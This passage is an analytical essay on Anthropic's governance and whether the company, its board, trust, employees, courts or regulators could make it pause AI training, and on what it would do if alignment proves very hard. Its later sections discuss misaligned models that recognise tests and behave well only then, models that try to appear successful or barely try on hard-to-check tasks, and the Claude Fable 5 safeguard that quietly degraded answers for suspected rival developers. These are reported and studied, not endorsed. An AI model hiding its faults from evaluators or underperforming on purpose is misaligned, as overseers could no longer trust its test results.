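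Many employees who stayed were also uneasy. On 24 November, *Scoop: Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and some insiders wanted to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Mills does not give separate figures for the two companies, so we can't tell how many of the worried employees work at Anthropic.

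One option under discussion was to use such models only internally. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which fits the company's view that the danger of sabotage arises first inside AI companies. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pre-training to allow for more security. Amodei's essay came six days later, so the article can't have caused the delay, though the arguments it described might have contributed.

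Staff are most likely to refuse en masse when a breach is obvious. They would find it much harder to organise against a series of defensible decisions, each supported by a respected colleague.

### The price of version 3.0

Anthropic's reputation for caution helps it recruit staff, win business customers and persuade policymakers, so losing it should hurt the company. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy is a useful test of this, because critics immediately and loudly said that Anthropic had gone back on its word.

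Investors don't seem to have minded the rewrite. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, and that its annualised revenue reached $47 billion, up from $10 billion a year earlier. The rewrite may still have reduced Anthropic's value. If it did so by 5%, the May valuation would otherwise have been about $1,016 billion, and nobody could have noticed the difference while the company was growing so fast.

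*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from June 2026, gives an earlier example. SaferAI, which grades AI companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after version 2.0 of the policy and to 1.7 in October 2025. The lower grades had no visible effect on the price investors would pay.

According to the commentary, this is because customers can see what a company refuses to sell, but not what it decides during training. Anthropic lost a $200 million Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted military use of Claude, and it told a court that billions of dollars of revenue were at risk. But the dispute improved its standing with businesses that want AI they can trust.

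Public anger can bring a quick correction when a fault is visible. In June 2026, researchers reading the documentation for Claude Fable 5 found a hidden safeguard that made the model give worse answers when someone appeared to be using it to develop a rival's system. About a day later, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Anthropic gave up little by doing so, however, and kept the restriction itself.

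If Anthropic skipped a pause, its customers would get a better model sooner, and most couldn't tell that security fell short of what the company had promised. Recruits and safety researchers pay closer attention. By the time of the listing, a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The effect on hiring is hard to measure, because companies rarely reveal how many candidates turned them down or why. Anthropic could also fill the vacancies with people who care less about pausing, which would make staff less likely to refuse later.

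The rewrite may also lead other companies to weaken their own policies, many of which were modelled on the RSP. The commentary cites a warning from GovAI, a research institute largely sympathetic to Anthropic's reasons, that companies might do this if Anthropic said its commitments had been unrealistic.

A prediction market on whether Anthropic would ever pause is the best available measure of how much trust the company lost. The estimated chance fell with each revision of the policy, from roughly a third to about 2% by June. Anthropic didn't lose any sales as a result, but if hardly anyone expects it to pause, it has less reputation to lose by continuing.

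### What a public benefit corporation owes

Delaware law allows Anthropic's directors to pause, because they must balance shareholders' interests against the company's public purpose. Under the statute, their decision counts as lawful if they were informed and disinterested and at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. A director who voted for an expensive delay could easily meet that test.

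A director who voted to continue could also defend that vote by arguing, as Amodei does, that humanity benefits when a careful company stays at the frontier. A court would ask only whether a sensible person could believe this, not whether it is true.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. The directors don't owe it to the public, so someone who feared or had been harmed by an Anthropic model couldn't use the statute to demand a pause. The shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

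Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, so 2% would be about $22 billion. The listing made it much easier to bring a case, because about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million at $83 each, would be enough. A few wealthy campaigners could buy that many, but they would probably still lose because the test is so generous to directors.

### Who can overrule the managers

The founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) share control of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that the LTBT holds a single Class T share that lets it choose a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share has economic value.

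Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that selling more stock doesn't dilute the Class F share. Unless most of the founders agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. Anthropic tells public shareholders that until then, they generally won't be able to change the result of any vote.

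This is good protection for a pause the founders want, since investors can't vote them out for missing a sales target, but it is much harder for anyone to impose a pause the founders don't want.

The LTBT chooses four of the seven directors, but Sharma (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that one of those four seats needs additional approval. If that director sided with the three whom the founders elect, the trust's other three directors would lose four to three. Dario Amodei sits on the board, and his sister Daniela chairs it. If both opposed a pause, four of the other five directors would have to vote for it.

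The trustees can't order a pause directly. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the prospectus denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. They could replace their directors with people willing to order a pause or dismiss the chief executive, but that might take longer than the training run. They would also need to learn of the problem in time. The original design gave trustees advance notice of certain key board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), but under the RSP managers can normally decide to continue training without asking the board.

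| Who | Can they impose a pause? | Can they end one? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and RSO | Yes | Yes, unless the board overrules them |
| Board | Yes, by majority vote | Yes, by majority vote |
| LTBT | Only by changing directors | Only by changing directors |
| Founders, through Class F | Only through the three directors they elect | Only through the three directors they elect |
| Employees, through Class E | No, though they can refuse to work | No |
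| Public shareholders | No | No |

OpenAI's rules are clearer about who can stop a release. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee of its nonprofit parent can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen anything that explicitly requires Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on such a decision. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but Sharma says only that it "helps oversee" model safety and security.

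Sharma argues that boards should decide beforehand who can impose a pause, what must change before work resumes, and who may override it. Sharma would also require anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before release, so that a chief executive can't go ahead first and explain later. Anthropic's procedure is closer to what Sharma warns against, because the board normally sees a Risk Report after the executives have approved it.

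The LTBT's own powers are not entirely secure. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. By June 2026, that required 85% of the voting stock and three quarters of the board, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees vote on a few such matters through their Class E shares, so they could help the founders overrule the trust or prevent them from doing so.

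Outside investors could rarely defend the LTBT in court. Sharma explains that to enforce the trust agreement, they would need to hold 10% of the relevant voting power for at least a year before suing and throughout the lawsuit. If ordinary voting shares made up half of Anthropic's value, 10% of them would cost about $55 billion. The trustees can enforce the agreement themselves, so the LTBT's strength depends mostly on how willing they are to confront the founders.

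Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The four current trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a national security think tank, and one seat is empty. People with such careers may be quite capable of standing up to a chief executive, but they would probably need technical advice to judge whether a training run was too dangerous. Much of the best evidence would come from the managers they were overseeing.

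### Whether the law makes Anthropic follow its policy

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it lets them rewrite those frameworks. This duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their frameworks must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and how they protect unreleased model weights. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change.

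The RSP is stricter about timing, because Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. But SB 53 doesn't enforce the RSP. Anthropic writes in a footnote that it deals with such laws in "separate compliance frameworks", so breaking the RSP would violate SB 53's rule only if Anthropic had made the same promise in its compliance framework. Even if it had, it could amend both documents before continuing.

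The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework. That should discourage Anthropic from claiming to have paused when it hadn't. But only the state attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At the third quarter's rate of sales, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes. The fine wouldn't deter a company willing to break a pause for money, though the publicity from a lawsuit and the documents it could reveal might.

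New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for published frameworks. It requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition would have been much closer to a legal duty to pause, but the version agreed with the governor omitted it.

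The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Anthropic has signed the accompanying code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance. Under the code, companies go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Unlike the RSP's two duties to delay, this commitment doesn't lapse because a competitor is careless.

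The weakness is that the company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable and is the first to apply them. It may also revise its framework, though it must send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. But European regulators can challenge the result, require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's sales stayed at the third quarter's rate for a year, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, at least comparable with the likely cost of a six-week training delay.

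### Misleading investors

Because Anthropic has sold shares to the public, it can also owe damages under federal securities law if it misleads investors about something important and they lose money as a result. If the misleading statement is in a prospectus, buyers generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. So Amodei would take a serious legal risk if he announced a training delay that wasn't happening.

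Securities law does much less to make Anthropic keep a promise to pause. A company doesn't commit fraud merely by changing its mind about a promise it made sincerely, and Anthropic states in the RSP that the policy will change. Shareholders also have to show a loss. If Anthropic secretly skipped a required pause and its shares rose because the new model arrived early, shareholders would have little basis to sue. They might have a strong case if a disaster later revealed the skipped pause, but by then it would be too late for a pause to prevent the disaster.

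The threat of lawsuits may even make the company's promises vaguer. If Anthropic says it "may" delay a model when it has concerns, the statement is hard to prove false. A clause that specified exactly when Anthropic would pause would be more useful to outsiders, but it would also make it easier to sue the company for breaking its word.

### The shutdown of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide within hours.

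The order came after Amazon's chief executive took a report of a jailbreak to the White House. The White House called the problem "very serious" but kept its evidence classified. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first programme for paying people to find software flaws, reviewed a technical account of the jailbreak and disagreed. She thought the model was working as intended and that other public models could do the same.

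Both models were still offline when the commentary appeared later that month. Fable was evidently available again sometime in the third quarter, because Mowshowitz lists problems with how it retains customers' data among the reasons for Anthropic's difficult summer.

The commentary distinguishes this shutdown from what it calls a governed pause, which would begin before release, stop the company from building its next model, and follow a rule the company had accepted in advance. The June order removed finished models after their release because of how officials interpreted an export law. It didn't require Anthropic to stop training a successor, and Anthropic couldn't have known beforehand which safeguards would satisfy the government.

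Anthropic can choose the timing of a self-imposed pause, explain the reasons and aim it at the most dangerous stage of the work, but it can also end the pause whenever it likes. Under the June order, the company couldn't decide for itself that its safeguards were good enough, or rewrite the order as it had rewritten the RSP. Such an order is much harder to evade than a voluntary policy, but it depends on the judgment of the officials who issue it. They might stop a fairly safe model for political reasons and ignore a dangerous one that they found useful.

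The shutdown also undermines some practical objections to withdrawing a model. Anthropic did it within hours, and its revenue still grew by nearly half between the second and third quarters. However, Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have depended on it. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses had used for a year would be much harder.

The commentary argued that nobody was in a position to make Anthropic stop building, and it listed three findings that would prove it wrong. The strongest would be Anthropic delaying something material after its shares existed and telling shareholders why. The training delay of November 2026 seems to meet that test, if six weeks is long enough to be material. But it is evidence that the managers were willing to stop, since neither the LTBT nor the courts had to make them.

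## What Anthropic says it would do if alignment proves very hard

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, even when nobody can check its work. Employees, trustees and courts might push Anthropic to keep a promise, but they can't tell the company whether alignment is achievable. In 2023 Anthropic described what it would do if alignment wasn't achievable.

### Three scenarios

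Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* (2023) six months before the first RSP. Anthropic didn't know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. It thought the task could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and divided that range into three scenarios.

| Scenario | How hard the problem is | What Anthropic said its role would be |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are already largely good enough | Speed up beneficial uses of AI and help with its wider effects on society |
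| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people | Gather evidence that safety methods fail, and "sound the alarm" |

Anthropic expected its research to matter most in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic one, it thought safety research was unlikely to reduce the risk much, so its main contribution would be to convince others of the danger. It also expected that only experiments on large models could produce compelling evidence of their dangers, so even its plan for the pessimistic scenario began with building them.

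### Whether the plan includes stopping

Anthropic wrote that in a pessimistic scenario "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". The sentence is part of the description of the scenario, and "we" could mean humanity, so it may not be the promise to stop that it sounds like. Anthropic described its own role as helping "the world's institutions" to prevent dangerous development.

Anthropic came closer to a promise when it discussed a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which it said its role could involve putting collective effort into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". This again seems to describe a halt by everyone. Anthropic would presumably take part, since it could hardly keep building such systems after saying that nobody should. It would also persuade few people if it raised the alarm while still training larger models. But it didn't say that it would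 stop first, or that it would stop if nobody else did.

Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if they could meet safety standards. The first RSP contained those commitments.

### "We would stop"

Amodei went further in November 2026. In the sentence where he rejected a pause, he wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This statement has no condition about competitors, so on its face it is stronger than anything in the current RSP.

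Read literally, Amodei's remark applies only if he stops believing that AI can be built safely. Suppose Anthropic concluded that researchers could solve alignment in twenty years, but that companies would build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in three. Building AI safely would still be possible, just not in the time available, so the remark wouldn't apply even though the danger would be extreme. This is roughly the near-pessimistic scenario, and Anthropic is more likely to face it than to prove that alignment is impossible.

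Amodei also didn't say what Anthropic would stop. It could end training and still use or sell the models it had.

In June he had sounded more reluctant. When Good Morning America (2026) asked him about a recent Anthropic statement on pausing, he said that all relevant AI developers, including geopolitical adversaries, would have to agree to a pause and that it would have to be verifiable. He added that "we should be willing to at least try". The two remarks are compatible if in June he was describing what would make a general pause work, and in November what Anthropic would do after losing faith in its own project. He would give the June answer to someone who wants Anthropic to stop today.

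Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that careful developers can make the risks very small. He thinks Amodei "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of racing to raise everyone's standards. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic would stop only after abandoning a belief that its whole strategy depends on.

### What the RSP would require

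Under the first RSP, Anthropic could have stopped without deciding whether alignment was possible. Anthropic wrote that the higher safety levels might require "research or technical breakthroughs", and that it would pause scaling whenever it couldn't meet a level's requirements. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said it might need, for example, to study a model's inner workings closely enough to show that the model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. Nobody knew how to do this. If the finished rules had required it and nobody had ever learned how, the pause would have continued.

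The original policy required Anthropic to show that its models were safe enough, so a lack of progress would have counted against continuing. This was probably the policy's best feature if alignment is very hard.

In version 3, Anthropic moved the hardest of these requirements into its recommendations for the whole industry. Those recommendations warn that once models can automate AI research, they may do much of the analysis behind a developer's safety argument and may be able to tamper with the evidence. But if Anthropic itself can't make a safety argument of this kind, it has to delay only in the two situations that depend on its rivals.

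No version of the policy appears to contain a test for whether the pessimistic scenario holds. The capability thresholds concern what models can do and how much access they have. Five years of failed alignment research would not by itself cross any of them.

### Which scenario Anthropic thinks it is in

Anthropic doesn't seem to have given an official answer since 2025, but two of its leading alignment researchers have published their own views.

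Hubinger wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* for his colleagues and published a version of it in November 2025. He used Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which has levels named after achievements such as the steam engine and the Apollo programme. P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science, ranks above Apollo. Hubinger thought current models were "pretty well aligned", but that alignment could easily be as hard as Apollo. He had seen little evidence against this. He was somewhat sceptical that it was as hard as P versus NP, though he thought it might come close.

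He was still worried because researchers hadn't yet faced the difficult parts of the problem. People could still read a model's work and find what was wrong with it, and the misaligned models they had caught were bad at hiding it. His greatest concern was training models to pursue long projects in the real world, such as running a company, because this rewards them for gaining resources and power. In early 2024 he had put the chance that such training would be catastrophic at 20–25%. Almost two years later, companies had done so little of it that he could infer almost nothing about this danger from their models' good behaviour.

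He had become more optimistic about another danger, that pre-training alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model. He lowered his estimate of the chance of this from 5–10% to 1–5% after much larger models showed no sign of it. So evidence can change his mind, at least about dangers that developers have been able to observe.

Jan Leike, another Anthropic researcher, was more hopeful, and wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that he was more optimistic than ever. Anthropic measures alignment partly by having one AI system try to provoke bad behaviour in a model while another judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models had improved a great deal in six months. But Leike wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because they could understand what their models produced, and that nobody had solved alignment for superintelligence.

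Both men seem to place Anthropic in the intermediate scenario without ruling out something worse. Amodei's September essay fits this too. He hopes an extra year or two of research will greatly reduce the risk, which it wouldn't do in a pessimistic scenario.

Outsiders don't even agree about current models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that these models often try to appear successful, and seem to "barely try at all" on tasks that are very hard to check. Hubinger and Redwood are partly weighing different faults, but if experts disagree this much about models whose work people can still read, they will probably disagree more about later ones.

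In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. Hubinger's essay suggests that Anthropic didn't have that evidence in late 2025.

### How Anthropic might miss it

Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone had built very powerful systems. A misaligned model that can recognise a test has a reason to behave well during it.

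A clean result on alignment tests is reassuring only if the tests would probably have caught a model that was hiding its faults. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone thinks there is a 30% chance that we are in a pessimistic scenario, and a new model then passes all its tests. If a model would pass 95% of the time in a better scenario and 80% of the time in a pessimistic one, because it hides its faults, the chance of a pessimistic scenario falls only to about 27%. If better tests cut the pass rate in a pessimistic scenario to 20%, that chance would fall to about 8%.

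Leike had some evidence that this problem was still small. Anthropic had found and removed training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise when it was being tested. The final model recognised tests less often and also behaved better. If the model had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, we would expect its behaviour to have got worse.

Clear failures can also be hard to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that if its attempts to make AI safer failed, this would be a "key indicator" that the problem had no solution. But research fails for many reasons. Leike reported that his team spent a good part of 2025 on supervising AI in difficult tasks with no clear right answer, and made little progress. The team didn't really know why, and its best guess was that it had chosen unsuitable tasks. That may well be correct, but a team in a pessimistic scenario could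 give a similar explanation after every failure.

False alarms make this harder. Early in 2025, Leike was so nervous about new models lying and cheating that he wrote an internal memo. Later models improved, and he now says the memo "didn't age well". If Anthropic had stopped because of that memo, it would probably have stopped too early. But people who remember one mistaken warning may wait longer before acting on the next.

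Anthropic's researchers also hope to hand much of the work to AI. Leike wants to build a model that is as good at alignment research as people are, and trustworthy enough to work out how to align its successors. Hubinger supports this but warns that there may not be enough time to do everything at the end. This could be the best plan available, but the harder alignment looks, the more Anthropic seems to need a more capable model to help solve it, which can become a reason to continue development.

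The people interpreting all this evidence run a business that depends on success, so it is hard for them to be impartial about evidence that would end their company. To his credit, Amodei has been candid about the commercial pressure. Fortune (2026) quoted him in February as saying that the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values was "just incredible", and that Anthropic was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold. He had previously said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, it would lose and "stop existing as a company".

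### The demand for stopping criteria

Critics want Anthropic to write down what would make it stop. Hubinger defended his old claim that the conditions for a pause were very clear. One critic replied on LessWrong that the RSP had left out the condition that turned out to matter most, whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea. Another reader asked whether Anthropic would go ahead, however great the risk, rather than slow down significantly on its own. Karnofsky had written that version 3 didn't mean this, but also that he didn't expect such a policy to make any leading company pause significantly on its own.

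Häggström wants companies to stop now, without waiting for a criterion. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI was improving itself. With six generations, Anthropic's new 14-day waits would add 84 days. The waits also can't replace a criterion, because each ends after 14 days, whatever the researchers have found.

Anthropic replies that nobody can write precise criteria yet. It says in the RSP that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It made a similar point in 2023, when it compared designing the safety levels to building an aeroplane in flight.

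This is a good reply to a demand for exact numbers, since Anthropic had to replace several of its early tests, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing. Karnofsky could release a rough version of his private document on when pausing alone would be right, and say that it wasn't binding. Outsiders could then compare Anthropic's conduct with its earlier view of what would justify stopping.

Anthropic could also set a criterion for its ability to detect misalignment, which is easier to measure than the difficulty of alignment. Hubinger recommends that researchers deliberately build misaligned models to practise on. Anthropic could give its auditors 20 such models, mixed with ordinary ones, and promise not to train anything more capable until they found at least 18. The numbers are only examples, and a model that became misaligned by accident might be harder to catch than one built for the purpose.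 But if the auditors failed, Anthropic would know it couldn't rely on its clean test results, without having to settle whether alignment was possible.

### If others would continue

Anthropic's argument against stopping alone seems at first to apply in the pessimistic scenario too. If competitors will build the dangerous system anyway, Anthropic won't prevent that by stopping.

But the argument depends on Anthropic's presence improving the odds. If nobody can control the system, who builds it matters much less. This also weakens Amodei's point about authoritarian states, since a government that built an uncontrollable AI couldn't use it to dominate anyone.

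The earlier comparison between continuing and stopping shows how quickly the case for continuing can weaken. The figures below are again invented. The last column shows the probability of a stop by Anthropic leading to a general halt above which stopping is the better choice.

| How hard alignment is | Chance of a good outcome if Anthropic continues | If it stops and others continue | If everyone halts | Stopping is better above |
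|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard but solvable | 70% | 50% | 85% | 57% |
| Nearly unsolvable | 15% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Unsolvable | 1% | 1% | 50% | Any chance at all |

In the last row, Anthropic gives up nothing by stopping, so "we would stop" is consistent with its objection to pausing alone. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right for moral reasons as well as for its effects. Many people would say that a company shouldn't build something it expects to kill people, even if someone else would build it anyway.

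The middle row is harder. Anthropic's presence still helps a little, so its leaders could say they were reducing the danger, and they wouldn't yet believe that safe AI was impossible. If they thought there was only a 5% chance that others would follow Anthropic in stopping, they would continue, even though they put the chance of disaster at 85%.

They could also say that Anthropic had to stay at the frontier to collect the evidence it would need to sound the alarm. That was a reasonable argument in 2023, when models were too weak to provide much of that evidence. It is less convincing now that Amodei describes models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Anthropic could study those models and publish what it found without training a more capable one.
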